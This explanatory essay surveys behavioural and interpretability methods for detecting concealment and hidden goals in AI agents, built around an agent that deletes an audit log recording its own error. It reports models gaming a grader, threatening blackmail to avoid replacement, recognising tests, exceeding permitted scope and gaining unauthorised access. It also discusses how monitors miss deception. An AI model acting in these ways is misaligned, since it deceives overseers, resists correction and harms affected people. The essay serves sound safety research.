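Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that behavioural tests are better suited to assessing a model's abilities than its aims. If developers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on the relevant task. A model that holds back will score badly, so training pushes it to use whatever ability it has. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already scores as well as an honest one, so training does not push it to change. Testing for deception also means competing with a capable system that is trying to escape detection, which Hubinger thought could be harder than training a system that does not deceive.

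Hubinger therefore proposed testing how well a developer understands what kind of model it has and why training produced it. The required understanding would increase with the model's abilities, and behavioural tests would continue. He acknowledged that nobody knew how a developer could demonstrate such understanding. One existing method checks whether the parts of a network named in an explanation are enough to produce a behaviour, but an explanation that names the whole network would pass this check despite being useless.

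In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the models work. He compares looking for deceit in a model's external behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. One can learn something from the answer but should not rely on it. He hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan that could find tendencies to lie or seek power, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to be able to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

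The comparison is fair for interviews but less so for controlled experiments. Researchers can count how often an agent deletes logs with and without a record of its error, even if the agent would lie when asked. But the counts are only informative if the agent behaves as it would elsewhere, and a deceptive agent that recognised the experiment would have a reason to behave differently.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that auditors, insurers and certification bodies should rely on internal evidence as well. They propose designing models so that an auditor can trace a decision to the components that produced it. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model's internals that fail under scrutiny and would give auditors false confidence. The seriousness of that danger depends on what each method can establish.

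### Training a probe

*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's research, lists three requirements for claiming to have found an internal representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it affects what the model does, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts. A belief could also meet these requirements, so researchers need further evidence to show that a representation is a goal.

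A probe provides a way to identify a representation. Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent's activations contain the information that a log records one of its own errors. They collect many sessions, labelling those in which the log does so 1 and the others 0. They run the model on each session and save the activations h from one layer at a chosen point, such as the last token before the agent's next command. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

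p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only w and b, to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The sum runs over the sessions, and y is each session's label. If h had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −0.5, the total would be 2 and the probability 0.88. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers. The researchers then test the probe on sessions they did not use for training.

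If a probe does well, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, an agent that has just read a log will keep many of its details in its activations, most of which have no effect on what it does next. Even a good probe also makes mistakes, which matter a lot when the thing it is meant to detect is rare.

Goals are harder to probe for than facts. Researchers can check whether a log records an error, but to train a probe for the goal of concealment, they would need examples in which they already knew a model had that goal. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without such independent knowledge. He does describe progress towards probing for whole statements. Researchers have combined separate probes for names and countries with one that detects which name goes with which country, and used them to recover the statement that Greg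 lives in Italy from a model's activations.

### Patching activations

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information. In a well-known experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saved its activations as it answered "Paris". They ran it again with scrambled activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and it no longer gave that answer. They then repeated the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the saved activations in one place. Where this brought "Paris" back, those activations carried something that the answer depended on. A common way to score the effect is

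recovery = (p_patched − p_scrambled) / (p_clean − p_scrambled)

where each p is the probability of "Paris". If it were 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the scrambled run and 0.7 after patching, the recovery would be 75%.

Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those just before the output. When researchers altered that layer so that the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had evidently changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

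Researchers can also edit the representations that a probe detects. One team trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. Probes could still recover which piece stood on each square. When the team altered the activations to represent a different piece, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Grzankowski regards this as a real spark of intelligence by Dretske's standard, if the findings hold up. The team needed complicated probes to distinguish black pieces from white. Others later found that simple linear probes worked if trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead, so researchers can find a real representation and still be wrong about what it represents.

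A model may use a representation for some purposes and not others. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French, using the Jacobian lens, a method that links patterns of activations to the words they make a model more likely to produce later. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to. Similarly, a state that affects how an agent explains a deletion may have had no part in causing the deletion.

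These interventions are also unreliable. *J-Space* reports a range of tests in which researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength, and in 101 at double strength.

Successful patching shows that the model uses the information, but not that the information amounts to a goal. For example, GPT-J used the location of the Eiffel Tower to answer a question, but having the tower in Paris was not a goal of the model.

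### Splitting activations into features

With probes and patching, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of components, called features. In a common version, it turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is a fixed pattern of activations that belongs to one feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Training adjusts W, c, b and the patterns to reduce

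loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises the use of many features at once. In the largest version Anthropic's researchers trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, only around 100 of 34 million features were active at a time. They inferred each feature's meaning from the text and images that activated it, and Claude did much of the labelling. Just under half of the features seemed to make sense. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

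An active feature suggests that some information is present. Researchers can strengthen or suppress the feature to test whether the model uses that information. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. But most features seem to be concepts or general tendencies. Chalmers points to a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters someone. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, so the feature does not show that the model has flattery as a goal. A feature for concealment would be as ambiguous. It might become active because the agent planned to hide something, because it suspected an intruder of hiding something, or because it had read the word in a file.

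### Translating activations into text

Of these methods, natural language autoencoders come closest to what Chalmers asks for, because they produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations h from one layer at one token and writes an explanation of up to a few hundred words. Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts h from the explanation alone.

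Nobody has an answer key for what the activations mean, so the researchers score the round trip. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all the activations, then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for explanations that led to better reconstructions, and the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

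The two copies could in theory have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them on. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

An explanation can score well even if some of its claims are false. The explanations often included false details about the text the model was reading, such as phrases that did not occur in it. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may also infer things that the activations do not contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method, recommends looking for recurring themes and seeking independent confirmation.

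The score also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and that part could contain important information. *J-Space* describes a component that accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations but had a disproportionate influence on its reports and reasoning.

Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 standing instructions saying that even numbers earned a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random pattern, so the explanations had captured something Claude was using in this case. However,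 the setting was artificial, and Claude's choice between odd and even changed with small details of the prompt.

In a more realistic case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". It gave no reason for this in its written output, but the explanations of its activations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. These explanations attribute a goal to the model, which a probe or a list of features would not normally do. Claims about goals are also the hardest to check, because researchers can compare a claim about the text with the text itself but have nothing comparable to check a claimed motive against.

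### What concealment would look like inside the agent

In the audit-log experiment, the agent deleted the log in 30% of runs when the log recorded the agent's error, and in 4% when it did not. With access to the model's weights, the company could look for the following.

| Finding | Method | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion, the agent represents that the log records its error | Probe, features or text translation | A tidy agent that has read the log |
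| It represents that deleting the log will remove the record | The same | An agent that foresees this effect but does not aim at it |
| Weakening these representations makes deletion less likely | Patching or steering | An agent that has learned to treat error messages as rubbish |
| Changing its beliefs about how to hide the error changes what it does | Edits to particular beliefs, over many runs | An agent that hides errors only as a means to something else, such as a good rating |

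The two halves of the experiment provide natural pairs for patching, but the company would have to choose carefully what to patch. Replacing all the activations for the error entry with those from a clean log should reduce deletions to about 4%, but this would only repeat the external experiment, because the model would in effect be reading the clean log. A more informative patch would remove only the information that the error was the agent's own and keep the information that the log contains an error message. If deletions then fell, the agent could not simply be treating error messages as rubbish. The company should also check that a random change of the same size has little effect and that the patched agent still deletes temporary files. Otherwise, deletions may have fallen only because the patch damaged the model.

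To show that concealment was a goal, the company would have to change the agent's beliefs. It could edit the activations so that the agent represents a second copy of the log on another server. An agent that wants to hide its error should then target the copy too, or leave both alone if it cannot reach the copy. If the agent instead represents that its supervisor already knows about the error, it should lose interest in the log. The company could also tell the agent these things in writing, but a suspicious agent might take the message for part of a test. Editing the activations leaves nothing suspicious in the text, though the agent might still notice the edit. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude that they might inject a concept into its activations, it sometimes named the concept correctly.

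The timing of a model's internal states also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations of its activations referred to deception only when it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. In the audit log case, thoughts of concealment that appeared only as the agent wrote its closing report would be weak evidence about why it had deleted the log earlier.

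Finding no sign of concealment would not show that the agent is concealing nothing, because interpretability tools miss a lot and concealment may not correspond to a single internal state.

The repeated runs showed that the error caused most of the deletions, but not which ones. Internal inspection could examine the original session itself, if the company kept the model's weights and the session's full text, including any hidden reasoning. The company could run that text through the model again, recover almost exactly the activations from just before the deletion, and look for signs of concealment in them.

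## The case that neither approach is enough alone

Suppose the company reruns the session in which the agent deleted the log, and its tools detect signs of concealment in the activations just before the deletion. The company still has to decide how far to trust those tools, and whether outsiders would believe the results. Some researchers think that neither behavioural nor internal evidence is enough on its own in such a case. They would use both, though they disagree about which should count for more.

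### One standard for both methods

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the usual case for internal inspection rests on a double standard. He agrees with its supporters that behavioural tests can never give certainty, because a deceptive model could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear. But he thinks interpretability has equally deep flaws, and that its supporters, who once included him, are more forgiving of those.

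Researchers who look inside a model and find no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out. They could try running only the parts they understand, but the rebuilt network can still carry unnoticed information in the exact values of its numbers. When a reader mentioned a probe that detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar settings.

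Nanda is more hopeful about external measurement than one might expect of an interpretability researcher. Investigators can put the same questions to many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. They can tempt a model with an apparent chance to misbehave, or edit its written reasoning so that it seems to have already concluded that nobody is testing it. For the first very powerful systems, he expects easier gains from reading written reasoning than from interpretability.

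He doubts that any of this will be highly reliable against AI far more intelligent than people, loosely defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends combining imperfect safeguards to make deception harder and riskier. Interpretability belongs among them partly because it should fail in different ways from behavioural tests.

### Evidence that people will act on

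In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers how a company might respond if it suspected its model of serious misalignment, meaning that the model has aims its developers did not want. The company might have to withdraw the model or spend far more on safety, and Greenblatt thinks internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade it to do either.

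Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained an addition to a model that honestly reports the model's predictions. It reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences and that these are unlikely to be accidental, but no human can follow the explanation of how the action would cause them. He doubts that this report would trigger a strong response, even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape.

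On this view, internal findings are mainly leads that can help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, which other people can then see for themselves. Investigators have to be careful, because a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned. In the audit-log case, signs of concealment in the activations would be a reason to run the test with a second copy of the log, and the company would present that test's result to its board or a regulator.

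Anthropic designed at least one experiment for such an audience. In its blackmail exercise, Claude managed email for a fictional company and threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular.

Greenblatt's claim is a prediction about people, and it could be right even if internal evidence is more accurate. It could also become less true over time. Courts came to accept DNA matches that no juror can check, after laboratories had tested the method on samples of known origin. For a similar test of internal tools, the only models whose real motives are known are those that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular flaw.

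Greenblatt allows some exceptions. Internal evidence might be enough if the suspicious reasoning also predicted the model's behaviour. Staff who believed the evidence could tighten safeguards without convincing everyone else, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular finding. He also accepts that his view has an uncomfortable implication: if a harmful action is too subtle for people to understand even with help, a misaligned model could take it without leaving any evidence that would persuade them.

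### Judging methods by a measurable task

By late 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) propose choosing methods by whether they help with a "proxy task", which researchers can measure on today's models and which should track progress towards a more distant goal. The same test applies to methods that work from inside the model and from outside it. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the written reasoning or training a probe, and try more complicated ones only when those fail.

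Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. But altering activations can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that the behaviour changed because the model no longer suspected a test.

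The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had expected probes built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

A proxy task can mislead as well. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review, regards misleading proxies as the programme's main risk. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more harshly that pursuing better scores will crowd out understanding. Its example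 is the natural language autoencoder, whose verbaliser can invent the thoughts that overseers want to monitor.

Nanda and colleagues answer that a task can test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives someone should be able to predict the smallest change to its prompt that would stop the deception. Researchers can also try to uncover a goal that others have hidden in a model. Goodhart's problem still applies to both tasks, but researchers would find it hard to do well at them by measuring something irrelevant.

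Others think the field is giving up too soon. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that much of AI safety no longer aims at the kind of scientific breakthrough that could solve misalignment. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Cammarata gives a more technical reason for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions, and reports that ordinary improvements in the design of an image model made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

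Stanford's Chris Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, researchers would still have to work out how billions of them combine into something like a goal.

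### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating activations into text has worked better, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

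One reason for the change is that external evidence may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that overseers can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate real incidents. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

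External records are still the practical way to find such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of these incidents because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such a search can establish that a model broke into a system, but often not what the model was trying to do, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

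### What a low-risk judgement rested on

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combined many kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating had been "very low". Anthropic first claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Its other claims drew on how it had trained the models, what its alignment tests had found and how well its monitoring worked.

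Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but made no redactions.

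The reviewers' judgement therefore depended little on knowing what the models intended. A model that can't do much damage without being caught is fairly safe whatever its goals. This argument is sensible, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. METR had also relied on the models' limited abilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By November 2026, METR had much wider access to Anthropic's data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low when it reviewed the August report's section on automated AI research, but it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. As abilities grow, developers will have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about intent.

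### When both methods miss the same thing

People who favour internal inspection can object that two weak methods may share a blind spot, which only a much deeper understanding of the model would remove. Suppose behavioural tests miss a share m₁ of agents that conceal their errors, and internal tools miss a share m₂. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss. If each method misses 20% of these agents and the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 4% escape both. If ρ is 0.5, 12% escape. If ρ is 1, both methods miss the same 20%, and the second adds nothing.

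The two approaches are likely to miss some of the same problems. If an agent hides its errors only in circumstances that no test reproduces, its behaviour in the tests will show no sign of this, and its activations probably won't either. Anthropic lists misalignment of this kind among the limitations of its risk report, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Researchers also tend to train tools for reading a model's internals on examples they have labelled by behaviour, so mistakes in the labels carry over to the tools.

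Researchers can measure how much the methods' blind spots overlap by training known flaws into models and recording which ones each method misses. They can then combine methods that miss different flaws. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging because changing the model's activations exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed completely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that it was treating its situation as a possible test when its output did not mention one, and they confirmed these signs with independent methods. But methods that miss different planted flaws may still share a blind spot for flaws that nobody planted. A model with information about how it is checked could also search for behaviour that escapes every check.

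### When the methods disagree

Supporters of external measurement can also object that using both approaches leaves open which to believe when they conflict. If behavioural evidence always takes precedence, internal evidence seems redundant. Otherwise, someone has to specify when internal evidence should override it.

Suppose the company tests another agent and a probe for concealment fires, but the agent passes the behavioural test by deleting the log equally often whether or not the log records its error. In earlier trials, the probe fired for 60% of concealing agents and 5% of innocent ones. The behavioural test was passed by 30% of concealing agents and 95% of innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the probe result multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and the behavioural result multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Together they multiply the odds by 3.8. If the company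 initially put the chance of concealment at 1%, it should now put it at nearly 4%.

Neither method has to be preferred by default, and the answer depends on how often each is wrong. Calculating that answer requires assuming that the two methods make mistakes independently. It also requires their error rates, which nobody knows for motives that arise without anyone planting them.

A 4% chance would justify simple precautions, such as keeping a second copy of every log, but probably not withdrawing the agent. This fits Greenblatt's view that a company can use internal evidence to guide its own safeguards even when that evidence would not persuade outsiders to make major sacrifices. Conversely, if an agent deletes only the logs that record its errors and internal tools find nothing, the company should usually rely on the behavioural evidence, because those tools miss so much.

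The company can also use the disagreement to design its next test. If the probe is right, the agent should treat logs of its own errors differently in some situation, and the sessions in which the probe fires most strongly are a good place to look for it. If a long search finds no such situation, the company should trust the probe less, but it still could not rule out concealment, because the agent might behave differently in situations the search did not cover.

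## Whether behaviour can single out one intent

External measurement can reveal what an agent was reading and how well it understands its surroundings. Supporters and critics of the approach disagree about whether enough of this evidence would leave only one account of what the agent was trying to do. Statisticians would call the agent's intent identifiable if no two intents produced the same data, however much data there was.

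Known theorems show that, under some conditions, a capable agent's choices reveal what it knows about the world, but that an observer cannot infer its goals from those choices without assuming something about how it reasons. Tests also cannot detect a goal that affects behaviour only outside them.

### Recovering content from physical traces

Even the faintest layers of the execution footprint can reveal the text a model is processing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, and recorded its processor's electromagnetic emissions. They could tell from these alone which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression", the model was producing, with 97.2% accuracy. Their reconstructions of 1,024 user prompts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the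 originals, where 1 is a perfect match, and 88.7% contained the exact keyword. They reconstructed a prompt to say "hello pregnancy", for example, as a request to echo back "hello pregnancy".

The task was easier than one would guess from these figures. Every prompt in that test told the model to say "hello" and one keyword, so a reconstruction could get the keyword wrong and still resemble the original. The researchers had recorded each of the 50 words about 2,400 times beforehand. For words they had not recorded, the right word was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. They also fixed the processor's speed, which an eavesdropper could not normally do.

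Cruder signals reveal less. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) measured how long models that accept images took to process them. Square images took about 2.3 times as long as elongated ones, so another program on the same computer could infer an image's shape from the processing time. Memory activity also helped distinguish dense images, such as X-rays, from pages of text.

All of this is content, meaning what someone asked or showed the model and what it replied. The company with the deleted audit log already has the content of its session, so even a perfect reconstruction from the server's emissions would only duplicate it. That text fits a blunder, a misreading and a cover-up equally well. Alhalawani and colleagues did recover the prompts by first estimating some of the model's activations, so a physical trace can carry some of the information that is used in internal inspection.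 But someone would still have to interpret those activations, which is no easier when they come from an antenna.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Intent depends on knowledge. An agent cannot delete a log to hide its error unless it knows that the log records the error. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that under certain conditions an observer can recover this kind of knowledge from an agent's choices alone.

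Their theorem concerns an environment with a set of states and a set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The experimenter gives the agent goals made up of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P with

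|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that comes within 10% of the best possible performance, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

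In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a command frees disk space 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find out whether the agent knows this. The observer sets the goal of running the command 100 times and getting either at most k successes or more than k, and the agent's first action commits it to one or the other. A competent agent bets on more than k when k is 20 and on at most k when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, so the observer can infer that the agent acts as if the probability were about 0.7, without asking it for an estimate or looking at its activations.

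In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem's assumptions exclude such agents. The method fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can choose perfectly whatever the probabilities of moving between states are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

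Language models usually choose their words partly at random and rarely see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided δ is below one half. An agent that only had to do half as well as the best could toss a coin at every bet, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Oddly, the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the environment's true states even where the agent cannot see them. Cifuentes thinks the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

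A working server has practically endless states and changes constantly, so these error bounds do not apply to the agent that deleted the log. The company could still use the idea by giving the agent tasks that are hard to complete without knowing what an audit log records and what deleting it would remove. Consistent success would be good evidence that the agent has this knowledge, but not that the agent used it in the original session.

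The main limitation for questions of intent is that the experimenter has to supply the goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems, each of which involves using two known things to work out the third.

| Known | Worked out | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Behaviour | Planning |
| World model and behaviour | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and behaviour | World model | The theorem above |

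An investigator who suspects a hidden objective knows only the model's behaviour. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, it is impossible even in principle to recover both the model's goal and its world model from behaviour without further assumptions.

Agents with different beliefs and preferences can make the same choice. Suppose an agent decides whether to delete a log by multiplying the chance that someone will read it by how much the agent would mind. One agent thinks the chance is 10% and would mind 10 units. Another thinks it is 50% and would mind 2 units. The product is 1 unit for both, so they make the same choice. The investigator could try to make their beliefs equal by telling each agent that an auditor reads every log, which would raise the products to 10 and 2, but this works only if the agents believe it.

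### Different rewards, same behaviour

An agent's goals can remain ambiguous even when its beliefs are known. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent tries to get the highest total. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

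Suppose an agent can either delete a log and then finish its task, or finish at once and leave the log in place. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the log | 0 | 1 |
| Finish with the log gone | 1 | 0 |
| Finish with the log in place | 0 | 0 |

Under both functions, deleting the log and then finishing earns 1, while finishing at once earns 0. Both agents therefore delete the log, although agent A's goal is for the log to be gone and agent B's goal is to perform the deletion. A third function that gives 0 for everything also fits this behaviour, because it makes every course of action equally good.

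A and B are an instance of a general rule. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and E is the average over the states that might come next. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it, so its preferences among courses of action stay the same. In the example, γ is 1. Φ is 1 while the log is gone and the agent has not yet finished, and 0 otherwise. Adding these terms to reward A gives reward B. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a proof that an observer cannot remove this ambiguity by watching the agent in one environment, even if the observer knows exactly how the environment works and how often the agent makes each choice.

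The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Ng and Russell's proposal to choose the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward, but the agent's real goal may be one of the rewards it excludes.

Changing the environment works better. Suppose a backup job restores the log as soon as anyone deletes it. Agent A now gains nothing from deleting the log and will not do so if it takes any effort. Agent B will delete it every time it is restored. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, summarise earlier work on an agent that always acts optimally. If an observer can watch such an agent in every possible environment, only the scale and starting point of its rewards remain ambiguous, and neither affects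 what it prefers. Observers may not need to identify the reward this fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a less fully identified reward can still carry over to new environments if it was inferred from sufficiently different ones. So far, these results support running more varied experiments, which supporters of external measurement already recommend.

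### Separating goals from mistakes

Real agents do not always act optimally, so Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

They show that any reward function at all fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit. The agent in the audit-log experiment, which deleted the log far more often when it recorded the agent's own error, might fit any of these descriptions:

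| What the agent wants | How it turns this into behaviour |
|---|---|
| To hide its errors | Fairly competently, though other considerations often win |
| To have its errors seen | Perversely, by choosing the actions that serve its wishes worst |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores wishes and happens to delete some logs |
| To do exactly what it does in each situation | By taking the action it wants most at that moment |

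All four predict the same deletions in the original experiment and in any other the company could run. Observation in every possible environment would resolve the ambiguity between rewards A and B, but not this one.

Scientists often choose the simplest of such rival descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the first two descriptions are almost equally simple, because adding two minus signs to a program for one turns it into a program for the other. The last two are close to the shortest possible, because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to generate the behaviour, which any correct description must include. The description a sensible person would accept must also specify where and how the agent falls short of its goals, so it is probably longer.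 Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it.

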